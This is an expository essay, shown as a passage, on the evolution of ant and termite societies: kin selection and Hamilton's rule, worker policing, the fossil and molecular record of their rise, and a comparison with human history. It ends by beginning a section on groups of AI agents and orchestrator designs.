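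Longhorn crazy ants can clear a route for a load in a way that looks like planning, without any ant having to picture where the load will go. When researchers scattered small beads in front of ants carrying food, other ants moved beads out of the way before the load arrived, and the load got home sooner. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* traces this to a simple trigger. An ant that comes across a fresh scent mark left by a recruiting nestmate may start clearing, and once she has moved one bead she has a 25% chance of moving another.

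Ants also use objects as tools. Some species of *Aphaenogaster* drop bits of soil or leaf into liquid food and carry the soaked pieces home. When István Maák and colleagues offered two of these species unfamiliar materials in 2017, the ants came to prefer some that absorbed well, including artificial sponge. In 2020 Aiming Zhou and colleagues reported that black imported fire ants, which usually float safely on sugar water, responded when a detergent-like substance made drowning more likely by building sand structures that drew the liquid out of its container. *Mind as a Behavioral Inhibition Network* cites a looser case, in which *Formica japonica* ants sometimes carried off a sheet of less preferred food with preferred grains on top.

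In these experiments the ants used materials flexibly, and the fire ants adjusted to a danger the researchers had created. However, ants already carry sand and debris and drop them on liquids, so the tests show a familiar behaviour in a new setting. No test has shown a colony inventing a new kind of tool, or working out a plan for a situation unlike any its ancestors faced. Few experiments have tested for either, because researchers choose tasks that ants will readily attempt, mostly finding food, moving it and finding a home.

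## Theory and its tests: how sterile workers could evolve

Most of the ants that carry loads or search for nests together will never breed. Natural selection spreads traits through offspring, so Charles Darwin thought sterile workers were among the hardest facts for his theory to explain. He compared them to a well-flavoured vegetable, which is destroyed in cooking, though a gardener can grow more like it by sowing seed from the same stock. In the same way, parents that produce useful sterile workers may also leave more fertile young.

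### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton put this idea into a formula. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative can spread if the relative is likely to carry the same gene. It spreads when

r·b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely than chance the two are to share a gene by descent. Since r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, selection favors helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses, and a cousin only if the cousin gains more than eight. Biologists call this process kin selection. An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness.

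A worker raises siblings instead of offspring, so both sides of the rule need a weight:

r(siblings)·b > r(offspring)·c

Suppose a female could raise four young alone, or stay at home and add five siblings to her mother's brood. If her mother mated with only one male, the daughter is related by 1/2 to both her siblings and her own offspring. Weighted by relatedness, the five siblings count for 2.5 and the four offspring for 2, so she does better by staying. Because she is equally related to both, any gain in efficiency favours helping. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, stresses that the gain can be tiny as long as it lasts.

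If the mother mated with two males who father equal shares of the brood, half of the siblings are half-siblings, related by 1/4. Average relatedness falls to 0.375, and the five siblings are worth 1.875, which is less than 2. Selection then favors helping only if b is more than 0.5/0.375 = 1.33 times c. With k fathers, b must be more than 2k/(k + 1) times c.

| Fathers | Average relatedness to siblings | Gain in efficiency needed |
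|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | any |
| 2 | 0.375 | more than 33% |
| 5 | 0.3 | more than 67% |
| 10 | 0.275 | more than 82% |

### Why three-quarters sisters are not the answer

The table describes species in which both sexes have two sets of genes, such as termites. Ants, bees and wasps are haplodiploid, meaning that fertilized eggs become females and unfertilized eggs become males. A male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those they get from their mother, so they are related by 3/4. A female is related to her own daughter by only 1/2, so Hamilton suggested that she might pass on more of her genes by raising sisters. Nearly all the eusocial species then known were ants, bees and wasps, and the idea became standard in textbooks.

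It overlooks brothers, who get all their genes from their mother and to whom a sister is related by only 1/4. A worker that raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers therefore has an average relatedness of 1/2 to them, the same as to her own offspring. She could raise mostly sisters, but in 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare pointed out that if every colony raises three females for each male, the average male leaves three times as many offspring as the average female, which makes brothers correspondingly more valuable. The advantage of raising sisters survives only where nests with helpers raise a larger share of females than the population as a whole.

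The link between haplodiploidy and eusociality across species also broke down. Termites are eusocial but not haplodiploid, and biologists found the same in mole-rats, snapping shrimps and an ambrosia beetle. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, with Edward O. Wilson, add in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010) that nobody has found a eusocial species among some 70,000 species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives, or among 4,000 species of sawflies and horntails, all of them haplodiploid. Haplodiploidy may still help a little. Nonacs (2019) reports in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role* that, in a model by Lutz Fromhage and Hanna Kokko, both haplodiploidy and monogamy make helping spread more easily.

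### Monogamy at the origin

If relatedness mattered, colony life should have begun in families with one mother and one father. In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes and three colleagues (2008) tested this with mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants from eight of the nine lineages of Hymenoptera in which eusociality arose separately. They placed the records on a family tree to estimate how the first eusocial females in each lineage had mated.

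Single mating was the most likely original state in all eight lineages. The estimated probability of any other state was below 5% in each, and 3.4% for ants. Queens that mate with many males, as in honeybees and leafcutter ants, appeared only later. Having one breeding female at a time was also probably ancestral in most of the lineages, although the result for one group of sweat bees was uncertain.

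A second test looked at whether workers could still become queens. A worker that could leave and breed should stop helping if her mother's extra mates lowered her relatedness to the brood. No species with more than two effective mates per queen (a count adjusted for fathers' unequal shares of the offspring) had workers that could mate and replace her. In the ants, bees and wasps with sterile castes, workers lost this ability before queens began to mate with many males, or at the same time.

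The study's weak point is its comparison group. Wilson objected in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that the study lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial. If most solitary wasps also mate once, single mating at the origin of colonies is less surprising. Hughes and his colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether single mating came before colony life or arose with it. A 2010 study of birds by Charlie Cornwallis and colleagues partly answers the objection, because it found less promiscuity in species with helpers than in species without them. The second test also avoids part of the objection, since it compares eusocial species with one another.

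### The point of no return

Once queens and workers have different bodies, neither can live alone. Boomsma and Gawne regard this stage as a point of no return. A worker that cannot mate has no alternative to helping, so she stays even if she is less related to the young she raises. The queen can then mate with more males, and her colony benefits from the genetic variety. *The evolution of eusociality* cites evidence that genetically varied colonies resist disease better in a leafcutter ant and keep nest temperatures steadier in honeybees.

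Nonacs doubts that the evolution of sterile workers is irreversible. Sterile workers carry the same intact genes for reproduction as queens, so when queens began to mate with many males, mutations that restored workers' fertility should sometimes have spread. Workers of the queenless clonal raider ant have regained some fertility, but they still live in colonies, and no known ant species has returned to solitary life.

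### Workers that police one another

Most ant, bee and wasp workers that cannot mate can still lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into sons. A worker is more closely related to her own sons (1/2) than to her brothers (1/4), so she would gain by laying. Whether her sisters should tolerate it depends on the number of males the queen mated with, k, because a worker's relatedness to a sister's son averages 1/8 + 1/(4k).

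| Queen's mates | Relatedness to a sister's son | Relatedness to a brother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the queen has mated with more than two males, workers pass on more of their genes by raising her sons than by raising one another's. In 1988 Francis Ratnieks predicted that workers in such colonies would stop their sisters from breeding. The following year he and Kirk Visscher tested this in honeybees, whose queens typically mate with ten or more males. They put eggs laid by workers and by queens into hives, and the bees ate nearly all the workers' eggs within a day but left many of the queens'. About one honeybee male in a thousand is a worker's son.

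Later evidence on the cause is mixed. In 2004, Christian Pirk and colleagues reported that workers' eggs hatch less often than the queen's, so the bees may partly be clearing out bad eggs. That year, Robert Hammond and Laurent Keller compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produce. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared about twice as many species in 2006 and did find the predicted link. A study of the Saxon wasp had reported policing only in colonies whose queen mated several times, but a larger study in 2011 attributed the pattern to the age of the colonies.

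Policing can also benefit a colony directly, because a worker that lays eggs works less. Jason Olejarz and colleagues modelled this in 2016 and found that even small effects of policing on colony efficiency can override the prediction based on relatedness. The two explanations are compatible because any effect on efficiency enters Hamilton's rule through b and c.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks also found that, across nine wasp species and the honeybee, fewer workers tried to lay eggs where nestmates destroyed more of the workers' eggs. More workers laid eggs in colonies whose members were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if workers held back voluntarily. In these species, workers restrain themselves largely because laying eggs seldom succeeds.

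### The dispute of 2010

Wilson had helped popularize Hamilton's theory, but in 2010 he, Nowak and Tarnita rejected it as an explanation of eusociality. Their mathematical objection was that inclusive fitness requires each individual's fitness to be a sum of separate parts, one for each action. This fails when the effect of helping depends on what others do, as when a nest needs two guards and one alone is useless. They argued that where inclusive fitness does work, it gives the same answer as ordinary population genetics. They concluded that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds".

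Two of their models illustrate the disagreement. Both place individuals along a line, with the same relatedness between neighbours. Helping can spread if a death opens a place and the neighbours compete to fill it, but not if a birth comes first and the newborn pushes out a neighbour, so relatedness alone does not predict the outcome. Defenders of inclusive fitness reply that a full account also includes the neighbours who lose their places, who are often relatives. On that view b and c are net effects after competition, whereas the critics want them to be properties of the helpful act itself.

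The critics also proposed their own history of colony life. Groups form, often around a nest that is hard to build and can be defended. Their members already have useful habits, such as feeding larvae as they grow. A mutation then stops daughters from leaving. Natural selection acts on the traits that emerge from the group, and finally competition between colonies shapes elaborate castes. In the critics' model of the mutation step, a gene keeps daughters at home with some probability. The gene spreads only if even a few workers greatly increase the queen's egg output and reduce her risk of death, but it is easier to maintain once common. The critics concluded that close relatedness is a consequence of eusociality, not its cause.

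Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, a letter signed by 137 people. They argued that the theory is as general as natural selection itself, and that the critics had mistaken the simplifying assumptions of particular models for requirements of the theory. Their main evidence was sex allocation, the division of resources between sons and daughters. They wrote that inclusive fitness theory had explained up to 96% of the variation in sex ratios in comparisons across species, whereas studies in ecology and evolution explain 5.4% on average. They also noted that the critics' model assumed mothers who mate once, so it could not show that relatedness is unimportant.

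In *Nowak et al. reply* (2011), Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson conceded little to their critics. They denied having argued that relatedness is unimportant and called it one aspect of population structure. They said they knew of no study that had made an exact inclusive fitness calculation for an animal population and then tested it. They also said that population genetics could explain sex ratios without Hamilton's theory. The science writer Carl Zimmer found it odd that they did not explain how or cite a paper that did.

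The sex ratio results are good evidence that Hamilton's way of thinking leads biologists to correct predictions. They don't settle the mathematical question, since population genetics could produce the same predictions.

### Later work

In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015), Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller extended the 2010 model to allow for lower relatedness. This made eusociality harder to evolve, which contradicts the claim that relatedness is only a consequence of eusociality. Nowak and Allen (2015) objected in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* that the new models described hypothetical situations and that Liao, Rong and Queller had not used inclusive fitness to analyse them either. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that their critics now claimed only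 that other factors decide which species become eusocial when relatedness is high and constant. This, they said, was obvious from Hamilton's rule.

Nonacs traced another disagreement to a single assumption. His own model had found that helping usually spreads faster if mothers mate with several males, while Fromhage and Kokko had found the opposite. In his model, a surviving helper takes over the nest when her mother dies, whereas in theirs the group dies too. Changing that assumption in either model reproduced the other's result. Monogamy therefore matters most where helpers cannot inherit the nest.

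Field tests of Hamilton's rule have also given mixed results. Nonacs cites work on several bees and wasps in which helpers gained less than they could expect from breeding on their own. A helper may not have chosen her role. In the sweat bee *Megalopta genalis*, for example, mothers seem to make daughters stay by controlling their food. Other studies, including one of a sweat bee with both solitary and social nests, found that helping did satisfy Hamilton's rule.

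Defenders of Hamilton's rule call one version fully general. In it, b and c are the slopes from a linear fit to data on how many offspring each individual had. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) showed that this version always gives the right direction of selection, but so do infinitely many similar rules, including one that leaves out social effects altogether. Since all of these rules are correct, a biologist should choose the one whose terms match how helping actually affects fitness.

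If two helpers together achieve more than the sum of their separate efforts, for example, the rule needs a second benefit:

r·b₁ + [r + (1 − r)·p]·b₂ > c

Here b₁ is the ordinary benefit, b₂ is the extra benefit when both partners help, and p is the current frequency of the gene for helping. With r = 0.5, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 2 and c = 1.6, the left side is 1.5 when the gene is rare and 2 when half the population has it. The gene is at a disadvantage until its frequency passes 10%, after which it spreads. Fitting a straight line to the same population would give values of b and c that change as the gene spreads, which would hide why it spreads only above 10%.

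*Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen 2025) also cautions that all such fitted rules describe selection that has already happened and do not predict it, because the researcher has to know the change in the gene's frequency before calculating b and c. A field biologist who estimates costs and benefits in advance uses Hamilton's rule in a riskier and more useful way.

In the latest challenge, two supporters of Hamilton, Fromhage and Michael Jennions, proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", an individual's own offspring plus its weighted effects on relatives. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this counts some offspring twice, once for the helper and once for the relative who received the help. Suppose full siblings help each other, each giving up 2 offspring so that the other can have 3 more. The double count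 gives 3 − 2 = 1, so selection seems to favor helping. Hamilton's rule gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which matches the result from population genetics.

### Multilevel selection

Multilevel selection is natural selection analysed as acting both within and between groups. Selfish members may do better than helpful ones in every group, while groups with more helpers do better than groups with fewer.

Consider a hypothetical case with two groups of 100 individuals that reproduce asexually. Without helpers, each individual would have ten young. Each helper has one fewer, but the other members of its group have five more in total.

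| | Helpers among parents | Young produced | Helpers among young |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20% | 1,080 | 18.4% |
| Second group | 80% | 1,320 | 78.7% |
| Both groups | 50% | 2,400 | 51.6% |

Helpers become rarer in each group and yet more common overall, because the second group produces more young. An equation that George Price published in 1972 separates the two effects:

w·Δp = Cov(W, P) + E(W·ΔP)

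Here w is the average number of young and p is the overall frequency of helpers. W and P are the same quantities for each group, and Δ marks a change over one generation. The first term on the right is selection between groups, 0.36 in this example, and the second is selection within groups, −0.17. Dividing their sum, 0.19, by the average of 12 young gives the rise of 1.6 percentage points.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. On average, 68% of a helper's groupmates are helpers, compared with 32% of a selfish individual's. The difference, about 0.35, is the relatedness within groups. Multiplied by the benefit of 5, it gives 1.8, more than the cost of 1. When relatedness is high, groups differ a lot from one another and little within themselves, which is when selection between groups is strong. Hamilton used Price's equation in 1975 to connect the two views, and many biologists now treat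 them as two ways of dividing up the same change.

The equivalence is easy to show when costs and benefits add up, as they do here. van Veelen and colleagues argued in 2012 and 2014 that it does not always hold, and they built a model of group selection that they say cannot be analysed using inclusive fitness. If the two methods do agree for a given colony, no measurement of gene frequencies can show that one is true and the other false, so biologists have to choose the one that makes the causes easier to find.

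### Where a colony's cohesion comes from

Kin selection theory explains a colony's cooperation by the genes its members share, and predicts conflict where their genes differ. Wild and West consider a termite queen and a worker who could swap roles. If the breeder produces f offspring with the other's help, a worker related to the queen by 1/2 would gain f and lose f/2 by swapping. Cooperation therefore also needs something that prevents the swap, such as a body that cannot breed, nurses that control the larvae's food, or policing.

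That control is weak in stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*. Workers seal each larva in a cell with all its food, and queens and workers grow in cells of the same size. As a result, far more larvae become queens than the colony can use, and the workers kill most of them. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) uses Hamilton's approach to model this conflict.

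The 2010 critics attribute colony cohesion to the queen and the nest. They treat workers as an extension of the queen's genome, so competition is between queens with their workforces. In their view, a colony stays together because a place in a defended nest near food is worth more than a place outside it. This explains why ecology matters so much among families with the same relatedness, but not why workers lay eggs and destroy one another's, which an extension of the queen would have no reason to do. Workers also carry their father's genes, and Liao and colleagues found that workers can evolve to act against the queen.

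On the multilevel account, a colony holds together when its members gain more by outcompeting other colonies than by outcompeting one another. Honeybees fit this account. Their queen mates with many males, which lowers the average relatedness between sisters to about 0.3, but the workers still cooperate closely because policing leaves them little to gain from competing within the hive. Supercolonies of Argentine ants, whose nestmates can be no more related than strangers, are harder for any of the three accounts to explain.

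Complete relatedness does not remove the need for control. Workers of the ant *Platythyrea punctata* can produce daughters that are copies of themselves, so most nestmates are clones with nothing to gain genetically by cheating. Anne Hartmann and colleagues reported in 2003 that these ants still attack nestmates that start laying eggs when the colony has enough egg-layers, because too many lower its output. Clonal raider ants, which lay eggs and raise brood in alternating phases, kill nestmates whose ovaries are active at the wrong time. Clones are the closest insect parallel to copies of one AI model, and colonies of both species still need to detect and stop members that reproduce when it would harm the colony.

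## Fossils and dated family trees: how long the rise took

Ants and termites lived in colonies for roughly 50 million years, and probably much longer, before they became common. The evidence comes from fossils and from family trees built from DNA, and dates from either can be wrong by ten million years or more.

### Amber and rock

Insects fossilize best in amber, which is hardened tree resin, and in fine-grained rock from the beds of lakes. A fossil proves that its group existed by a certain date, but the group may have begun much earlier. To estimate how common a group was, paleontologists count its share of all the insects from one deposit. Engel, Grimaldi and Krishna (2009), in *Termites (Isoptera)*, collected such counts for termites from 20 deposits, including these:

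| Deposit | Age (million years) | Termites' share of insect specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Baissa, Siberia | 137 | 0.1% |
| Crato limestone, Brazil | 110 | 1.0% |
| Burmese amber | 100 | 0.2% |
| New Jersey amber | 90 | 0.4% |
| Baltic amber | 45 | 0.2–0.3% |
| Kučlín, Czech Republic | 40 | 6% |
| Bembridge Marls, England | 34 | 2.5% |
| Dominican amber | 18 | 2.8–5.6% |
| Andance, France | 15 | 10% |
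| Oeningen, Germany | 15 | 2% |

No deposit from the Cretaceous period (145 to 66 million years ago) has more than 1% termites, and none from the last 40 million years has less than 2%. *Phylogeny of Termites Inferred from Mitogenomic Data with a Large Taxon Sampling* (Song, Ji and Su, 2026) repeats the usual summary that termites rose from under 1% to between 5 and 10% by the Miocene (23 to 5 million years ago). This slightly oversimplifies the record, because three of the six Miocene counts are below 5%, and two counts of the same Dominican amber differ by a factor of two.

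The counts also depend on which insects get trapped. Most termites feed inside wood or travel through covered tunnels, so resin seldom catches them. Engel and colleagues point out that many species of the largest family, the Termitidae, forage in the open, and that these are the most common termites in Dominican amber. Part of the rise may therefore be due to termites that were easier to trap. Location matters too, because the Dominican and Mexican ambers are the only major insect deposits of the last 23 million years that formed in the tropics. But location can't explain the whole increase, because termites also became more common within Europe, where they make up at most 0.5% of the insects in deposits from 45 million years ago and earlier, and 2 to 10% in the later ones.

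Collectors also bias the record. In collections from the Crato limestone, mayfly larvae outnumber adults by about four to one, but a controlled dig there produced 151 larvae and no adults, according to *Unmasking a gap*. Collectors had presumably favored the rarer winged adults. Some periods also left hardly any fossils. Few insect deposits survive from the ten million years after the asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous, so fossils cannot show how ants and termites fared just after it.

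### Dated trees

Researchers can use DNA to date splits between lineages where there are no fossils. Mutations accumulate over time, so the more the DNA of two living species differs, the longer ago their lineages split. Researchers use fossils of known age to convert those differences into years. Suppose species A and B differ at 3% of the sites compared, and a 30-million-year-old fossil seems to belong to A's branch. If A and B split at about the time of the fossil, a third species that differs from both at 6% of sites split off about 60 million years ago. Real analyses use many fossils and let the rate of change vary between branches.

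The method gives the wrong date when the fossil is put in the wrong place on the tree. If the fossil belongs to an extinct side branch that split off before A and B separated, it doesn't date their split. The true split might be 20 million years old, and the 60 million years would shrink to 40. Engel and colleagues compared 38 living and 38 extinct termite species on 108 traits and found many misplaced fossils. None of the many Cretaceous fossils that earlier workers had put in the living family Hodotermitidae belonged there. A tree calibrated with those fossils would have made the family seem far too old.

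Family trees built from living species can also underestimate extinction. Hellemans, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Termites became the dominant decomposers of the tropics after two diversification pulses*, sampled 1,377 termite species, almost half of those described. They consistently estimated an extinction rate near zero, although fossils show that many termites died out. The family Mastotermitidae, for example, has only one living species but was once much more diverse, as Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Primitive new termites (Blattodea, Termitoidae) in Cretaceous amber from Myanmar*. Hellemans, Wang and colleagues therefore relied on net diversification, the rate at which species form minus the rate at which they die out.

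A preprint of the same study dated the origin of termites to about 132 million years ago, later than the termite fossil from Baissa in Siberia. Both dates can be right if the fossil termite belonged to an extinct side branch, because a family tree of living species goes back only to their last common ancestor.

### Social long before abundant

Termites probably branched off from wood-eating cockroaches in the late Jurassic, about 140 to 150 million years ago. They certainly had castes by about 99 million years ago. *Termite colonies from mid-Cretaceous Myanmar demonstrate their early eusocial lifestyle* lists three species from Burmese amber whose castes have different bodies.

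Genetic estimates place the first ants around 145 million years ago, according to *Mutualistic interactions between ants and fungi*, but for a long time the oldest reliable fossils were only about 100 million years old. In 2025 Anderson Lepeco and colleagues described an older fossil from the Crato limestone that had been in a Brazilian museum collection. Ferrari (2025), in *Researchers find oldest ant known to science*, reports that it is 113 million years old and roughly half an inch long. The species, *Vulcanidris cratensis*, is a "hell ant", a member of an extinct subfamily with scythe-like jaws. Smithsonian Magazine cites Lepeco as saying that the jaws moved upward, whereas the jaws of modern ants close from the sides. The rock's age is disputed, and *A new remarkable Early Cretaceous nelumbonaceous fossil bridges the gap* gives about 121 million years as more plausible.

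Cretaceous ants were rare but not primitive. *A Diverse Ant Fauna from the Mid-Cretaceous of Myanmar* (Barden and Grimaldi 2014) describes 24 wingless ants in Burmese amber, which belong to nine new species and vary widely in size and shape. Wingless adult ants are nearly always workers. According to *Fossil amber reveals springtails' longstanding dispersal by social insects*, ants and termites make up no more than 2% of the insects at any Cretaceous site. Most Cretaceous ants belonged to subfamilies that have since died out. *Beauty or the Beast?* treats it as likely but unproven that they died out at the end of the period.

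Ants became much more common in the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), some time before termites did. Ants make up about 30% of the insects in Dominican amber. The paleontologist Phillip Barden told NJIT, his university, that ants and termites together made up 35% of insect specimens by the Miocene. Ants are probably overrepresented in amber because many of them walk on tree trunks, where resin can trap them.

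How long each group was social before it became abundant depends on the starting date chosen. The table uses end points of 40 million years ago for termites, when the first deposit with more than 1% termites appears, and 45 million years ago for ants, the age of Baltic amber.

| Start of the clock | Termites (million years) | Ants (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated origin | 100–110 | about 100 |
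| Oldest fossil | 97 | 68 (76 if the Crato limestone is older) |
| Oldest fossils with a worker caste or wingless adults | about 59 | about 54 |

Engel and colleagues estimate that the rise took 100 million years for termites and 70 million for ants. The first row may overstate how long it took, because nobody knows whether the earliest members of either lineage already had workers. The last row is a minimum, since older fossil workers may not have been found yet.

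### Two bursts of termites

For the 2026 study, the team sequenced 1,756 new samples, which covered almost every termite species in the Americas and included 206 species new to science. They found two periods in which termites formed new species unusually fast. The first came near the end of the Cretaceous, among the drywood termites (Kalotermitidae) and then in the Neoisoptera, the branch that includes the Termitidae. The second, stronger one followed a sharp global cooling about 33 million years ago, when rain forest shrank and savanna spread, and lasted into the Miocene.

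*Innovation and ecological collapse gave rise to the tropics' most important decomposers*, a press release from OIST, the Japanese institute that led the work, describes two bursts of new termite traits about 30 million years apart, each after an extinction event. The traits include eating soil, building nests from droppings and farming fungus. The paper's abstract more cautiously reports bursts of species formation and places the first in the Late Cretaceous, possibly before the asteroid impact. The institute acknowledges that the proposed trigger is hypothetical.

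The second burst has better support because the fossil counts, which don't depend on DNA, rise in roughly the same period. The match is imperfect, since the 6% at Kučlín is several million years older than the cooling, though that is one site. The Termitidae are older still, since *The termites of Early Eocene Cambay amber* describes a member of the family that lived about 50 million years ago. Engel and colleagues knew of none older than about 30 million years.

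### When ants began to farm

In 2024 Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues used more than 2,000 gene regions to build dated family trees of 475 fungi and 276 ants. They found that ants began farming fungus about 66 million years ago, when the asteroid impact interrupted photosynthesis. Plants died in huge numbers and fungi flourished on the remains, so ants that could live on fungus had an advantage. Schultz told Smithsonian that the match in dates struck him as "way beyond coincidental".

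The explanation is plausible, and spikes of fungal spores in rocks from just after the impact support part of it. But the date is probably less exact than the match suggests, because earlier family trees put the start of ant farming at 55 to 60 million years ago (*The evolution of abdominal microbiomes in fungus‐growing ants*), well after the impact. The oldest known nests of farming ants are less than 10 million years old, so fossils cannot show which date is right.

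Farming did not make these ants abundant at once. *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* reports that they kept only small, slow-growing gardens for about 30 million years. Schultz and colleagues date the full domestication of one crop to about 27 million years ago, when dry habitats spread in South America and probably cut the farmed fungus off from its wild relatives. Leafcutters appeared 15 to 20 million years ago. Termites began farming 24 to 34 million years ago, and *Oligocene Termite Nests with In Situ Fungus Gardens* describes fossil gardens in Tanzania from about that time.

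### What explains the rise

Flowering plants are the most familiar explanation for the success of ants. *Macroecological diversification of ants is linked to angiosperm evolution* argues that these plants created warm, wet forests for tree-nesting ants, and later spread into open country and provided food there. *Evolution of Insect Pollination Before Angiosperms and Lessons for Modern Ecosystems* dates the rapid diversification of flowering plants to between 115 and 90 million years ago. The difficulty for this explanation is that ants stayed rare for tens of millions of years afterwards.

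*The Angiosperm Terrestrial Revolution buffered ants against extinction* (2024), which drew on about 24,000 fossil records, concludes that flowering plants may have helped ants survive more than they helped them multiply. In *Testing tribe-specific macroevolutionary responses to palaeoenvironmental changes in ants* (2026), Campana, Jouault and colleagues had expected flowering plants to be the main driver of ant evolution. They compared 22 scenarios for 30 groups of ants and found that changes in the physical environment explained 46% of the patterns, about as much as interactions with other living things did. For termites, Hellemans and colleagues favour changing climate and dispersal across oceans over new kinds of plant as explanations. But Engel and colleagues think the spread of grasses in the new savannas, which are flowering plants, set off much of the growth of the Termitidae.

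Extinctions may have emptied niches that ants and termites then filled, but they can't explain why these two groups filled them, because the same niches were open to every survivor. Extinction also fits the early termite record poorly, because termites were still only 0.2 to 0.3% of the insects in Baltic amber, some 20 million years after the asteroid impact.

A new diet is a more specific explanation for the termites' rise. Soil-eating termites now make up more than half of all termite species, according to OIST, and the ability to eat soil arose in the Termitidae shortly before the cooling. The older ability to live on wood with the help of gut microbes explains less, since termites had it throughout the tens of millions of years when they were rare. Diet can't be the common cause of both groups' rise, however, because most ants neither eat soil nor farm.

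Engel and colleagues conclude that "eusociality per se does not result in ecological success", and attribute that success to very large colonies with extreme division of labour. The older branches of both groups mostly live in colonies of dozens or hundreds, while army ants, leafcutters and mound-building termites, which all arose later, can have over a million workers. Vida, Calamari and Barden (2025), in *Post K-Pg rise in ant and termite prevalence underlies convergent dietary specialization*, likewise found that large colonies evolved mostly after the Cretaceous. They also found that mammals became strict ant- and termite-eaters at least 12 times, always in the last 66 million years. This may be because there were too few of these insects to live on before then, though mammals as a whole were also diversifying at the time.

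The first half of Engel's conclusion is better supported, because ants and termites both lived in colonies for a very long time without becoming common, so colony life alone was not enough. The second half is harder to establish, partly because fossils rarely preserve a whole colony and researchers have to estimate ancient colony sizes largely from living relatives. In termites, the largest colonies, the new diets and foraging in the open all occur in one family, the Termitidae, so researchers can't tell which of these explains the family's success. Matte and colleagues found that ant lineages with larger colonies have not diversified any faster.

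Barden says it isn't clear why ants and termites rose at around the same time, but he mentions the spread of flowering plants and a very warm period about 55 million years ago as possible causes. A shared outside cause seems likely because the two groups evolved their societies separately. Large colonies may have helped both groups exploit new habitats and food without having started the rise.

### Where the rise stopped

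Termites have been evolving for more than 130 million years but still live only between about 45°N and 45°S (Hellemans, Šobotník and colleagues, 2022, *Termite dispersal is influenced by their diet*). Cold limits them partly through their food, since the decay of wood that termites have found slows much more steeply in cool places than decay by microbes does. Ants range farther but are scarce in the coldest habitats. Neither group lives on the open sea, though termites have crossed it many times, probably on floating trees. It is unclear how soil-eating termites crossed, since they cannot live on wood.

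No species or lineage has eliminated the others, either. Cockroach Species File's *Euisoptera* lists 2,989 living termite species, not counting the Mastotermitidae, and ants have several times as many. Hellemans and colleagues think the Neoisoptera outcompeted the drywood termites, yet there were still 457 drywood species in 2009. Jouault, Swain and Sosiak (2026) found in *Diversity-dependent effects probably influenced the diversification of species* that two large ant subfamilies that earlier researchers had considered rivals, the Ponerinae and Myrmicinae, seem to have promoted each other's diversification.

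### The human pace

Our species is about 300,000 years old. People left Africa in large numbers around 60,000 years ago and had settled every continent except Antarctica by about 15,000 years ago, including cold regions that no termite has reached. They remained a single species and relied on clothes, fire and boats rather than evolving new body forms.

Farming allows a closer comparison. Ants took 46 to 51 million years to get from their first gardens to leafcutter agriculture. People went from the first crops to modern agriculture in about 12,000 years, roughly 4,000 times as fast. The gap is wider in generations. If a farming colony takes five years to produce new queens, the ants needed about ten million generations, while people, at 25 years per generation, needed fewer than 500. People could copy better methods instead of waiting for natural selection.

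The comparison makes the human rise look quicker in one respect, because it counts ants and termites from the origin of a whole lineage but people from the origin of one late species, whose ancestors had already lived in groups for millions of years. Like ants and termites, people were social long before they were abundant. For about 96% of the time our species has existed, everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and there were probably never more than a few million people at once.

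## Tests of groups of AI agents

A population of AI agents can grow much faster than an ant colony or a human society, because whoever runs a trained model can start as many copies of it as the available chips allow. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a file of numbers that stay the same once training ends, and a copy is one running instance of that file. Copies of one model start out identical but soon diverge, because they receive different instructions, read different documents and choose their words partly at random. Each copy can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context. It has no access to another copy's context, so copies can build on one another's work only through messages or files.

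van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an AI agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that calls the model again and again, runs the tools it asks for and feeds back the results. A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that work on one task.

Some groups of AI agents have a leader, called an orchestrator, that splits up the task, hands the parts to helpers and combines their results. In other groups the agents are peers. They debate in rounds of messages, or they read and edit shared files, so that one agent's unfinished work prompts another to continue it, which is a form of stigmergy. In the simplest method, several copies answer the same question without communicating, and a program averages the answers or takes the most common one.

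### One agent against several

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how its research product uses an orchestrator agent to direct helper agents that search the web in parallel. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic chose this design because each helper can read a great deal in its own context and pass on only the most important parts. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4, with helpers running Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks.

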